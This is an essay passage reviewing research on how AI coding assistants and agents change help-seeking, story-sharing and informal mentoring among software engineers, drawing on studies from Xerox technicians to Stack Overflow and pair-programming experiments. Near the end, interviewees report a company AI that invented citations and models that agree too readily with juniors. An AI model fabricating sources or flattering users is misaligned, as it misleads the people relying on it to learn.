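| Checking a piece of work | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Getting reassurance | 0.17 | 0.219 |
| Looking up information | 0.12 | 0.620 |

Some drop is unsurprising, because a person who has already had help needs less of it. The average drop of 0.24 points is also small, roughly what would result if three in four people marked one of the three ratings a point lower. But the ratings record only what participants said they would do, and saying they would ask took no effort. At work, an engineer with a plausible answer on the screen has to interrupt somebody to get a second opinion, and may ask much less often than she expects to.

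Whether the AI had assisted with the task or done all of it made no clear difference to help-seeking (p = 0.199). If that also holds for programming, moving from coding assistants to agents may not reduce questions much further, although handing over part of a presentation is very different from having an agent open thirty pull requests. Whether the AI had access to the company's own documents and messages also made little difference to help-seeking.

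Chow and colleagues also conclude that junior staff's relationships are more vulnerable than managers'. In the scenarios with AI, junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers on help-seeking. But that comparison left out the scenarios without AI, so it can't show that AI affected juniors more. Juniors may be more reluctant to ask for help whether or not AI is involved. The sample also included only 21 managers.

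### When colleagues can see the AI conversation

Who could see the conversation mattered more than any other difference in how people used AI. Intended help-seeking was 0.31 points lower when participants imagined using AI privately than when they imagined using it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could read the exchange. Half of the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, so the two averages together imply that intended help-seeking was only about 0.09 points lower with shared AI than without AI, but about 0.39 points lower with private AI.

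Participants' explanations match the drawbacks of asking quite closely. One said that with a shared conversation, they could ask a colleague for help "without me having to explain it from scratch". Another felt more comfortable because "I've proved to have tried already". A shared workspace could also let bystanders see requests again. If Oskar asked the agent for his export in the team's channel, Farid might notice and mention Lena's report before anyone wrote any code.

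That depends on Farid reading the channel. In the calculation above, the team asks AI 102 questions a week, or about 20 every working day. Few engineers would read all those conversations on top of their own work.

People may also prefer to keep their AI use private, and they have some reason to. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 American knowledge workers judged an imaginary colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. The participants were mostly comfortable with AI, and more than 70% worked for organisations that encouraged it. On a team where people look down on AI use, making every AI conversation visible might lead engineers to use a private tool instead.

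### What people did when they got the tools

Studies of behaviour at work give a more mixed picture than the surveys, and one of them contradicts the self-reports outright.

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tracked 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms gave a random half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Workers with access spent 1.3 hours less on email each week, but they replied to about as many email conversations as before and spent as long in meetings. The estimates are precise enough to make it unlikely that access reduced the number of conversations they replied to by more than about 2 or 3%.

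This is good evidence that people can save a lot of time on email without corresponding with fewer colleagues. It is weaker evidence about questions, because the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote, and an engineer with a quick question is more likely to ask by chat or in person. Only about 12% of the typical worker's close colleagues also had the tool, so any change in what the whole team considered normal would have been hard to see.

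Evidence from programmers fits the worry better. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used a natural experiment in open-source software to estimate how access to GitHub Copilot changed developers' work. Developers with access spent more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects, partly because they worked alone more. The effects were larger for developers of lower ability, who presumably have the most to learn from colleagues. *Beyond Productivity*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, infers that developers took their questions to Copilot and stopped asking their peers. That inference may well be right, but developers could also work alone more because coding has become quicker and project management, which involves other people, takes up less of their week.

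A randomised experiment at a European technology services firm contradicts the self-reports. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) studied 316 employees from 42 teams. Some got an AI assistant customised with the firm's own knowledge, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had more connections to colleagues than the control group and exchanged knowledge more often. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* puts the gain at about 7.8 new collaborators per person, compared with 1.1 in the control group. For knowledge-sharing, the gains were 5.2 with the assistant and 0.8 without it.

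These numbers should have fallen if AI had simply replaced colleagues. Büchsenschuss and colleagues suggest that the assistant gave its users more time to work with others and made them more worth asking. Specialists gained more than generalists as sources of knowledge. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as salespeople. On the payments team, this would be like Gwen getting more questions after the team adopted the agent because her colleagues now knew enough to ask good ones.

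Unlike the surveys of AI users, the experiment used random assignment. But HCL Review mentions a survey with a response rate above 95%, so employees probably reported the connections themselves. They may have been readier to report them after receiving a new tool that their bosses endorsed. The firm also ran training sessions, which could have introduced people to each other. Access to company knowledge doesn't seem enough to explain the result, since it made no clear difference to help-seeking in Chow's scenarios. Support and sales staff also depend on each other in ways that six engineers sharing a repository may not.

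These studies at least show that AI does not always reduce contact between colleagues. Chen and Stratton's finding that code review comments increased also supports this, as does Annunziata's survey, in which careful AI users consulted their colleagues more. None of these researchers counted the questions engineers asked each other before and after a team adopted agents. Castro, in *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations*, has registered a more directly relevant trial. It compares branches of a Ugandan bank with and without a customised AI tool to find out which kinds of contact with peers and supervisors remain essential.

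### Does AI remove only the trivial questions?

The number of questions colleagues ask each other may not matter much, because AI answers the ones nobody enjoyed answering, and developers often describe it this way. An intern interviewed for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026) thought asking AI about basic things was "freeing up the time and energy" of more experienced colleagues. The same paper cites interviews by Salomon and others in which developers reserved their questions to colleagues for complex decisions and matters that depended on context. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of small Italian software firms, developers found discussions with colleagues more effective when they had explored the topic with AI first.

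If each question takes a colleague ten minutes, answering 18 questions a week instead of 60 would save the payments team seven hours. Edwige Sacco, who works on workforce innovation at the consultancy KPMG, told Axios that she hadn't seen data showing that people interact less on "the things that matter".

Chow's experiment is some evidence against the reassuring view that AI removes the dull questions and leaves the valuable ones. Of the four tasks, AI reduced intended help-seeking least for looking up information, the most obviously trivial, and most for brainstorming, where a colleague might have had an idea the asker would never have thought of. Participants may already have been reluctant to bother anyone with a factual question, which could explain part of the difference.

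The filter also depends on the asker recognising when the AI's answer isn't enough. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a problem that only someone with experience would have seen. A newcomer would have had no reason to ask anybody about it. Oskar's request for an export was also trivial as a database question, and it became useful only when Farid asked what the export was for.

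So the objection is probably right about most individual questions but less convincing about all of them together. A team may learn almost nothing from forty dull questions except who answers which kind, but a directory needs that information, and the team could get it in less time. If the AI saves the team seven hours of answering each week, its members could each spend twenty minutes, two hours in total, telling one another what they had asked it. Lena would then have heard about the refund check before the summer, if whoever instructed the agent had remembered to mention it.

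## Communities of practice: how fixes travel as stories

Engineers also learn from colleagues without asking them anything. One engineer complains at lunch about an error that kept her up half the night, and a month later a colleague who heard her recognises it on his own screen. He can do that only if she told the story and their work is similar enough for him to have followed it. In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger used the term "community of practice" for a group of people who do the same kind of work and learn it from one another by doing it together.

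### Small real tasks at the edge of the work

Lave and Wenger called what apprentices do "legitimate peripheral participation." An apprentice participates by doing part of the real work, rather than exercises as a school pupil would. The participation is peripheral because the apprentice's part is small and some way from the hardest work. It is legitimate because experienced people accept that the apprentice belongs there and may watch them.

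One of their cases, which Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* quotes at length, is about tailors in Liberia. Apprentices learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They started by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later to cut the cloth. Handling nearly finished trousers showed them how the whole garment fitted together, and sewing showed them why the pieces had the shapes they did. They also avoided serious failures, since a badly sewn button does much less harm than a badly cut length of cloth. Oskar's one-line change to the deployment script was a task of this kind. It was real and fairly safe, and it led him through much of the system. Unfortunately for newcomers, small, fairly safe tasks are also the easiest to give to an agent.

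Apprentices also need to see what other people are doing. Lave and Wenger draw on a study by Edwin Hutchins of navy quartermasters, who work in a group of six to plot a ship's position as it enters harbour. Novices move through the six jobs in order, so the senior people have done all the junior jobs and can catch mistakes in them. But Hutchins noticed that only some tools let bystanders follow the work. Even from the next desk, a colleague can't follow somebody else's conversation with an AI on a laptop the way she could follow a pencil line across a chart.

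Wenger gave a fuller definition in 1998. In his article The Systems Thinker's *Communities of Practice*, he describes three things that members share:

- They deal with each other regularly over the work, which he calls mutual engagement.
- They have a joint enterprise, which is their own understanding of what the work is for. The payments engineers might see theirs as never charging anybody twice, whatever the company's plan says.
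- They have a shared repertoire of routines, tools, words and stories, such as the weekend of the double charges.

*What are communities of practice?* (Cox, 2005) reproduces Wenger's list of fourteen signs of a community of practice. Members start talking without preamble and set out a problem quickly. They have jargon and inside jokes. They also know what the others know, so a working community of practice would normally have a transactive memory too.

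A community of practice lasts as long as its members find it worthwhile to learn from each other, whereas a team exists to do a task and ends with it. A community may include people from several teams. Unlike a network, which is just a set of relationships, it centres on a shared subject. At the online shop, the engineers who connect services to banks and couriers might form one community across four teams, along with a former colleague who now works at the bank. The company could lose this community without any change to its organisation chart.

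### Four hours with a photocopier

The best-known study of stories at work is Julian Orr's *Talking About Machines* (1996). Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC), took the company's training course for photocopier technicians in the 1980s and then followed technicians on their service calls. Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells the study in detail.

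Xerox thought of the technician's job as following the manual. For each fault, the manual had a decision tree that directed the technician to run a test, follow a branch and replace a part. The manual didn't explain the tests. Xerox had adopted this style after the Vietnam War, when fewer technicians arrived with military training and it planned to hire less skilled people. It soon dropped the hiring plan but kept the manuals. The trees couldn't cover the quirks of each machine or faults that appeared after the engineers had written the manual. At least one tree ended in advice to replace every circuit board in the machine, at enormous expense.

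One fault came from Xerox's redesign of a circuit board that used to burn out when there was a short circuit in a dicorotron, one of four parts that managed the electrical fields used in copying. With the new board, the machine shut down instead and displayed the error code E053. The manual's remedy for E053 was to replace certain components, but dicorotrons weren't among them. A senior technician and his colleague Weber spent four hours on a machine with this fault.

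Orr found that technicians who were stuck like this told each other about similar cases. He calls this "a way of pushing the facts around" (quoted in Cox, 2007, *Reproducing Knowledge*). Each story suggests an explanation, which the technicians can compare with what the machine is doing. If it doesn't fit, one of them tells another story. In most of the hard cases Orr watched, the technicians already had the important fact and solved the problem by seeing it differently. In the E053 case, that fact was a second code, F066, which appeared only occasionally and looked like a mistake. The two men ran the machine until both codes came up together. F066 pointed to the copying parts, where they found a dead dicorotron.

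The senior technician then told the story to his colleagues. It takes about a minute to tell and is almost all jargon, but it includes the new board, the misleading code and the second code to wait for. Anyone who remembered it could avoid the four hours. The listeners also had reason to believe him, because they knew him and how good he was. He had a reason to tell it too, because technicians usually worked alone and their colleagues would hear about a clever repair only from the person who had made it.

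Technicians could also fix a machine without diagnosing the fault, by swapping in new parts until it went away. They called this "shotgunning" and disliked it because nobody learned anything that would help next time. An engineer who accepts an agent's fix without asking what was wrong is in much the same position, although the agent can usually explain what it did.

### Official and actual practice

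John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid used Orr's early findings in *Organizational Learning and Communities of Practice* (1991). They distinguished official ("canonical") practice, the job as manuals and training courses describe it, from actual ("noncanonical") practice, what people do to get the job done. They argued that every official account leaves things out, so people always have to improvise, and they do much of this in informal groups. Managers who enforce the official version, or try to stop staff talking, may therefore prevent the repairs they are paying for. According to Cox, one of Xerox's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling staff not to waste time on war stories.

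The argument depends on a single group of workers, and Cox doubts that they were typical. Their manual was unusually bad, managers were threatening their status, and they could meet unsupervised over breakfast. With a better manual and less free time, they might not have formed such a group. Orr himself described the manual as useful, and technicians trusted its wiring diagrams. He also preferred an older term, "occupational community", for people whose trade gives them a common outlook even if they never work together.

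Software teams often write their own runbooks, so the gap between official and actual practice should be smaller for them than it was at Xerox. But engineers can also write misleading documentation, such as Oskar's wiki page about a version of the tool that nobody used any more.

### An evening with the wrong error message

Here is an invented software equivalent of the E053 story. One evening the bank starts rejecting the payments service's requests with the message "invalid signature". Lena and Farid replace the key that signs the requests. When that doesn't help, they replace it again. After two hours, Farid notices that the times in the log are six minutes behind. The bank rejects any request that appears to be more than five minutes old, with the same error message it uses for a bad key. The machine's clock had drifted because a change to the company's firewall had cut the machine off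 from the server that keeps clocks correct.

Other engineers could hear about this in several ways. After an outage, many teams hold an incident review, a meeting to work out what happened. An engineer might attend from the shipping team, whose service signs its requests to couriers in the same way. The chat thread from that evening still contains the wrong guesses, so somebody who searches for the error next year will see that changing the key didn't help. Months later, Oskar proposes deleting a clock check that seems to do nothing, and Farid tells him in the code review to ask Lena about the night of the signatures first. None of these people would have known to ask about clocks.

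Now suppose Oskar gets the same error while working alone with a coding agent. The agent checks the clock within a minute or two and corrects it. A slow clock is a well-known cause of this error, so the agent doesn't need Lena's story and does much better than she and Farid did. But when Oskar closes the session, nobody else has seen the diagnosis, so nobody else can remember it, correct it or connect it with a problem of their own.

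Two weeks later, the engineer on the shipping team gets the same message, and her agent corrects her clock. Then someone on the returns team gets it too. All three repairs are quick and correct, but nobody knows that there have been three, so nobody suspects the firewall. If the engineers had talked about the message at lunch, they would probably have worked this out quickly.

A private session adds nothing to what the group knows unless somebody shares the result. Oskar could write two lines in the team's channel or mention the clock at the morning meeting. The company could also have its agents post every diagnosis automatically, but people may stop reading the posts. Developers already complain about poor AI-generated material. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found complaints about documentation and tutorials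 that left out essential steps or used code that didn't exist. The paper compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person saves time by producing material with AI and everybody else has to spend time checking it.

Baltes and colleagues found the discussions by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so most participants were probably already annoyed, and the posts can't show how common the problem is. One commenter also blamed layoffs of the people who used to maintain the documentation. Still, when anyone can add to a record without effort, somebody has to decide what is worth keeping, a problem Xerox faced in the 1990s.

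### Eureka, a database that technicians controlled

PARC's first attempt to help the technicians was an AI system that diagnosed faults from rules. Some technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but not much use, because it covered only common faults that everyone could already fix. The researchers then decided to collect what the technicians themselves had worked out in a database called Eureka. They first built it with technicians in France, partly because France was far from headquarters, which opposed the work.

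A technician with a useful fix wrote it up as a problem, a cause and a solution. A local expert helped improve it. A central group of technicians and engineers then checked it and removed duplicates. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who were helping to design the system refused because they expected payment to produce many bad ones. They asked to have their names on the tips instead. At a meeting in Canada, colleagues gave one man a standing ovation for his contribution.

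Brand gives these results, mostly from papers by the people who developed the system:

| Where | Technicians | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| French trial, after two months | 40 with Eureka, 40 similar ones without | About 10% lower spending on parts and 10% less service time |
| All of France | 1,300 | Service figures 5–20% better than the European average, depending on the product |
| Canada | 1,200 | Maintenance costs 5–8% lower |

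In Eureka's first year in France, about a fifth of the technicians contributed tips, and the average technician consulted the database more than twice a week. Eureka eventually reached all 25,000 of Xerox's service staff. It spread slowly in the United States, where the company sent out CDs and left technicians to teach themselves. Eureka's developers had wanted existing users to visit other technicians and talk about it.

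The French trial is the best of this evidence because it had a comparison group. But Brand doesn't say whether the researchers chose the forty users at random, and those users also received training, which may have encouraged them. The national figures could reflect other differences between countries. Cox points out that Xerox later sold the system as a product, and that a public relations firm advised the company to use PARC's research to improve its image. Most of the people reporting the numbers had a reason to want Eureka to look good, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

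The results suggest that practitioners will record fixes, and their colleagues will use the record, if practitioners control what goes into it. It is less clear that Eureka recorded stories. Cox argues that it kept the technical fix and lost almost everything else, including the history of a particular machine and how to handle a difficult customer. That loss mattered because about half of the faults came from customers misusing their machines. A tip about the slow clock in Eureka's format would have been enough to save Lena and Farid their evening. But it would probably have left out the two keys they replaced for nothing, and a listener learns from that detail to distrust the bank's error messages in general.

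Technicians still talked to each other after Eureka was introduced. Xerox had given them two-way radios at about the same time, after a trial in Colorado that Orr worked on, and they used the radios to help each other with diagnoses and to chat on the drive home. One technician called the radios and Eureka the two best things the company had ever given them.

### The end of questions on Stack Overflow

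Programmers had already built something like Eureka in Stack Overflow, where they voted on each other's answers and anyone with the same problem could read them years later. Because the number of questions on the site is public, it offers an unusually clear record of what happened when people could ask an AI instead.

Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied how the questions people asked changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700. Sharma concluded that the work left for people was on problems nobody had solved before. This fits the hopeful view that AI answers routine questions and leaves the interesting ones to humans.

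Since then, nearly all the questions have gone. The figures below come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), with the yearly totals converted to monthly averages:

| Period | New questions per month |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the highest month | 207,204 |
| 2016 | 182,000 |
| 2022 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 9,100 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |

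Sharma and Li had found an increase in new kinds of question on Stack Overflow, but in July 2026 the whole site received fewer questions than that increase. If programmers still need other people's help with unsolved problems, they no longer look for it there.

AI can't account for the whole decline. The monthly average had already dropped 39% between 2016 and 2022. Many users found the site's moderators hostile, and PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by newcomers were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But these moderation problems had existed for years while people still asked more than a million questions a year, and the fall after 2022 was far steeper. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 makes the later figures harder to interpret. The count also leaves out deleted questions and doesn't measure how many people still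 read the old answers.

Stack Overflow shows that programmers will stop adding to a common record when they can get a private answer faster, even though the record had helped millions of them. It is much weaker evidence about how a team behaves, because teammates have reasons to help each other that strangers on the site lacked. Oskar will see Farid tomorrow and may need a favour. Brown and Duguid would call the site's users a network of practice, meaning people who share knowledge but mostly don't deal with each other directly. Teammates can also ask each other questions that nobody could have asked on the site, such as why the payments script pauses for ninety seconds. A company could check whether its teams' conversations have also declined by counting the questions and replies in its engineering channels each month, before and after the teams adopted agents.

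### What the word "community" leaves out

Cox reports a common criticism that Brown and Duguid's picture of the technicians is too romantic. The word "community" suggests a friendly group whose members want to help each other. Wenger himself warned that relations in a community of practice can be full of conflict, but readers easily forget this.

Lave and Wenger knew that such groups can fail newcomers. They include meat cutters as an example of a bad apprenticeship, and warn that employers can use apprentices as cheap labour and keep them away from skilled work. They also cite a study of steelworkers on high buildings, where older men bullied apprentices so badly that it interfered with their learning. A software team can exclude people less dramatically. The best stories may be told over drinks, which a colleague with small children rarely attends, or in a chat channel she hasn't been invited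 to. She can ask an AI agent at any hour, so for her, learning through colleagues' stories may not be worth defending.

A group can also keep its knowledge from outsiders. Researchers at PARC found that many useful fixes never left the local team that discovered them, so they built Eureka. Technicians sometimes had good reasons for keeping quiet. When the radios made them more efficient, Xerox's managers decided the company could employ fewer of them. An engineer who suspects that her notes will help an agent do her job has a similar reason not to write them.

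Many engineering teams may never have had a community of practice to lose. Cox lists conditions that make one unlikely, including frequent reorganisation, temporary staff, time pressure and solitary work. Most of these were common in software long before AI. A team already working under such conditions could take its questions to an agent instead and lose very few stories.

The stories people do tell can be wrong or unhelpful. Orr's technicians liked strange faults best, so dull but expensive problems presumably got less attention. Cox, drawing on Stephen Gourlay, adds that the theory doesn't explain why a close group would learn to do the job better rather than learn to bend the rules or avoid work. Bad advice can also last for years because it does no obvious harm. For example, a team may tell every newcomer to restart a service twice, although nobody remembers what the second restart is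 for. An agent could probably find out in a few minutes whether it does anything, and the whole team would benefit if the person who asked told the others.

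## Informal mentoring: what juniors learn from review and pairing

A junior engineer can learn from the stories she happens to hear, but she also needs someone to look at her own work, say what is wrong with it and explain why. Some companies assign every newcomer a mentor for this. Informal mentoring is teaching that happens in the course of work, without a programme or an assigned mentor. Farid did it when he asked Oskar to add a comment about the pause, and Gwen did it when she showed him which line of the log to check. Neither would have called it mentoring, so their company would find it hard to notice if they did less of it.

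### How much teaching code review contained

Code review is a good place to look for informal mentoring because it leaves a written record. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft before AI could write code. They watched and interviewed 17 people who reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments.

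In the survey, 44% of programmers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. Only 8% put knowledge transfer first, though 38% ranked it in their top three. Learning came up much more in the interviews. All but one interviewee mentioned it, even though the researchers hadn't planned to ask about it. They thought code authors hear about better practices and reviewers find out about parts of the system they don't work on.

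The comments themselves looked rather different: only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and just 12 comments (2%) counted as knowledge transfer, a category limited to comments that sent the author to documentation or some other resource. The second-largest category was questions and answers about what a change was for, and a reviewer who gets such an answer also learns something. Reviewers also talked to the author in person in 20 to 40% of cases, and nobody could count what they said.

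Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Mentoring*, used a broader definition and far more data. (Zixuan Feng, who led this study, is not the Dana Feng who led *From Junior to Senior*.) They counted a comment as mentoring if it gave an explanation along with an instruction, a suggestion or a fix. They labelled 384 comments by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort 511,314 comments from 37 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects. They found mentoring in 27% of the 107,895 pull requests, and 63% of the people who commented on others' changes had done some mentoring.

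The study set a fairly low bar for what counted as an explanation. One example is a comment asking the author to rerun a step because a framework probably can't handle the load. Farid told Oskar much the same thing when the deployment timed out. Such a comment is useful but teaches much less than Gwen's story about the double charges. The study also couldn't show whether the developers who made the changes learned anything from the explanations.

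The mentor wasn't always the more experienced person. In half of the mentoring comments, the mentor had joined the project at least six months before the author. In another 34%, the two had joined within six months of each other, and in 16% the author had been there longer. Joining dates are a crude measure of experience, since an expert can be new to a project, but mentors had made more pull requests than the author in only 66% of cases. Newcomers apparently get a good deal of help from people who are nearly as new to the project.

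Chen and Stratton found more review comments at firms with AI agents, but they didn't measure how many of those comments explained anything. Running a classifier like this one on a company's pull requests from before and after it adopted agents would be a much better test than counting comments.

Teams have given up contact with colleagues for speed in code review before. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections of the 1970s, in which a small group went through the code together in a meeting. In the 1990s, researchers found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, and many teams dropped the meetings. That made sense if the meetings were meant to find defects. A company that judges AI reviewers by the same measure might drop human review too, and its defect figures would not show the loss of reviewers'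 explanations.

Kamalı and colleagues propose that agents do most of the inspection while people keep the key decisions, partly so that the team still understands its code. They also cite research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones. More rounds could mean more chances to teach, but a senior engineer with a long queue of changes may just write "fix this" without explaining why.

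### When the expert can work alone

Mentoring can decline even if senior engineers are as willing to teach as ever, because they may need less help. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes this in operating theatres. He spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five sites and then studied how trainees learned at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee takes part from early on and does more as she improves. Lave and Wenger called this kind of learning legitimate peripheral participation. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon sits at a console and can control the instruments alone. Trainees did much less in these operations, and the approved way of learning stopped working for most of them. The minority who became competent had specialised early, rehearsed away from the operating table, and operated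 near the limits of their ability with little supervision. Some of this went against hospital policy.

Something similar could happen on the payments team. Suppose Gwen has to connect the service to a second bank. Before she had an agent, she would have asked Oskar to write the forty tests because she had other things to do. He would have spent two afternoons asking her questions, such as why anyone would test for a refund that arrives before its payment. Now the agent writes all forty in a few minutes. Gwen used to teach Oskar because she needed the tests, so the teaching can stop without her deciding to stop it.

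Oskar is better off than the surgical trainee in some ways. He has the same agent as Gwen, so he can build something himself that afternoon, and he can break it in a test environment without hurting anybody. But without Gwen, he would have to think of the early refund on his own.

There is some evidence that senior engineers are taking on more technical work. In LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026*, a survey of 600 people, 52% of the most senior engineers reported an increase in hands-on work over the past year, up from 30% in the previous survey. But "hands-on" included code review and pair programming as well as coding, so the survey can't show whether these engineers are spending more time with juniors or working alone with an agent.

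An earlier survey, LeadDev's *AI Impact Report 2025*, asked 883 people whether they agreed that AI tools had reduced the direct mentoring juniors get from seniors. Of these, 38% agreed (10% strongly), 28% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Only 11% of respondents were ordinary software engineers, and most of the others were managers or senior engineers, so the answers come mainly from people who would be giving the mentoring. They might not notice the questions juniors have stopped asking, or they might blame AI for a decline caused by remote work or a heavier workload.

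Hiring also affects mentoring, because a team with no juniors has nobody to mentor. In the 2025 survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to reduce junior hiring in the long run, as did 62% in LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026). Respondents to the 2025 survey were less pessimistic about their own organisations over the next twelve months, with 24% expecting more junior engineers and 18% expecting fewer.

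If juniors become scarce, each one might get more of a senior's time. But a lone junior would have no peers to mentor her, and in the Apache projects about a third of the mentoring was between people who had joined at about the same time. The engineers one step above her would also get less practice at explaining things, and they will have to do the mentoring after Gwen leaves.

In the 2026 leadership survey, 84% of respondents thought AI would make it harder for juniors to enter and grow in the profession. Only 4% named supporting juniors' development as the main way AI was affecting their approach to talent, while 49% named training their existing engineers to use AI. Because the question allowed only one answer, a company could be doing a good deal for its juniors and still not be counted in the 4%.

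### Pairs of students, and students with Copilot

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Saarland University and Siemens recorded how two people interact at one screen, which surveys can't show. They gave 19 computer science students 45 minutes to complete the database functions of a small password manager. Twelve worked in pairs without AI, and the other seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot and said their thoughts aloud.

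The researchers divided the recordings into knowledge-transfer episodes. An episode starts when somebody needs to know something or offers to explain it, and it ends when the matter is settled or dropped. The pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and the Copilot users averaged 18, a statistically significant difference even with so few sessions.

The abstract nevertheless reports a "similar frequency of successful knowledge transfer episodes" in the two settings, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. Most episodes succeeded in both groups, and the success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with Copilot, but that difference is far too small to make up for having half as many episodes. The abstract's wording fits better if we count episodes per person instead of per session. A pair takes up two people's time, so 35 episodes comes to 17.5 per person, almost exactly the same as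 for someone working with Copilot. A manager who pays for both people's time might reasonably prefer that comparison. But one episode in a pair can teach both people, since the one who explains often finds a gap in her own understanding.

An episode also counted as a "success" whether the person understood what she had heard or merely accepted it without fully understanding it, which the researchers called trust. Copilot users ended episodes on trust more than twice as often as people in pairs did. One such episode ended with "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." If we care about what a junior will know next month, we should count trust episodes separately, which would remove some of Copilot's advantage in the success rate.

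The episodes also differed in subject. With Copilot, 84% concerned the code the students were writing, and no other subject accounted for more than 6%. The pairs also talked mostly about the code, but more of their episodes concerned other things, such as the programming language and what the task required. About an eighth of the pairs' episodes ended because the students got distracted by something unrelated, which almost never happened with Copilot.

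Copilot taught students things they hadn't asked about. Most of those using it had never worked with the database library in the task, and they forgot that a program has to commit each change before the database will save it. Copilot suggested the missing line in one function, and the students realised that they needed it in all the others. A human partner who knew the library would have done much the same.

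Several features of the experiment make the gap in numbers hard to interpret. A person thinking aloud alone may notice something and not say it, so Welter and colleagues accept that they probably missed some episodes. One person coded the episodes, although four others checked a sample. Most importantly, this version of Copilot suggested code but had no chat window, so users had no convenient way to ask it small questions. Many of the pairs' extra episodes were small questions that a partner answered in a few words. A student with a current agent could ask all of them. She might have more episodes than a pair does, but she might also accept even more of the answers on trust, because the agent would be right more often.

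Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current agent. The closest study is probably *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 computer science students worked alone with an AI, in pairs with one AI each, and in pairs that shared an AI. Students relied significantly less on AI-generated code when they had a human partner, and the effect was strongest when the pair shared the AI. They said they felt responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them because they knew their partner could see how they used it.

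This fits the trust result at Saarland, where the people who accepted things they didn't understand were mostly working alone. But Daryanto's AI followed fixed rules for when to step in and avoided giving away the solution too early, which is not how engineers normally set up an agent. The study also had no pairs without AI, so it doesn't show whether pairs do better with an AI than without one.

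### A patient teacher at any hour

Juniors have good reasons to prefer asking an AI. It answers immediately, at any hour, and doesn't get impatient with repeated questions. Human reviewers are often less kind. Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues cite research that found more negative than positive sentiment in review comments, and a fair amount of destructive criticism. Many juniors never had the attentive senior engineer that AI is usually compared with.

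The interviews by Feng, Yun and Wang provide some evidence for this reply. The researchers interviewed five seniors, gave ten juniors a debugging exercise, had five other seniors review the juniors' work, and asked everyone about mentoring. One junior said that the seniors on the team were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. When the same person was an intern, a mentor had remarked that every answer was on the internet, and the intern took this as a complaint about asking too much. A senior engineer had once been criticized for bothering more experienced colleagues, and said that AI had since replaced much of that.

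AI gave these people answers that their colleagues had been reluctant to give, so they weren't giving up much mentoring by using it. One junior had stopped watching video courses and now asked the AI for very small examples to experiment with. A senior engineer in the Anthropic staff study also thought that juniors learned faster this way.

But the juniors still asked colleagues why something was the way it was, because, as one put it, "the reason for a decision is sitting in someone's head". Another said that whoever wrote a piece of code could explain it better and faster than AI. A third had used a company AI that drew on sparse internal documentation, and found that it gave neat citations but made things up.

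That division seems sensible, provided the junior knows there is a "why" to ask about. The seniors were less sure that juniors do. One complained that juniors now reported that something was broken without offering any theory of the cause. Another said he taught by asking juniors why they had chosen an approach and what they expected to happen next, and thought that current models agreed too readily to do this well. An AI can ask such questions if told to, but a junior with a deadline probably won't tell it to, because answering them would slow her down.

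In the debugging exercise, ten juniors used the same agent in different ways. They had 30 minutes to find three faults, and five of them fixed all three. One of those five afterwards asked the agent how its fixes worked and took notes. Another junior relied heavily on the agent and fixed only one fault. A third was wary of the agent, asked it mainly about concepts, and fixed none. Neither heavy reliance nor caution guaranteed a good result, at least in half an hour.

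Six of the ten rated their ability to code without AI lower after the exercise than before, including all three who had started with the top score. They may have lost confidence or come to see their own ability more accurately.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports that AI use has become nearly compulsory for interns and junior developers, because some teams set deadlines that assume they will use it. A junior on such a team can't easily spend a morning working something out for herself, even if her mentor would approve.

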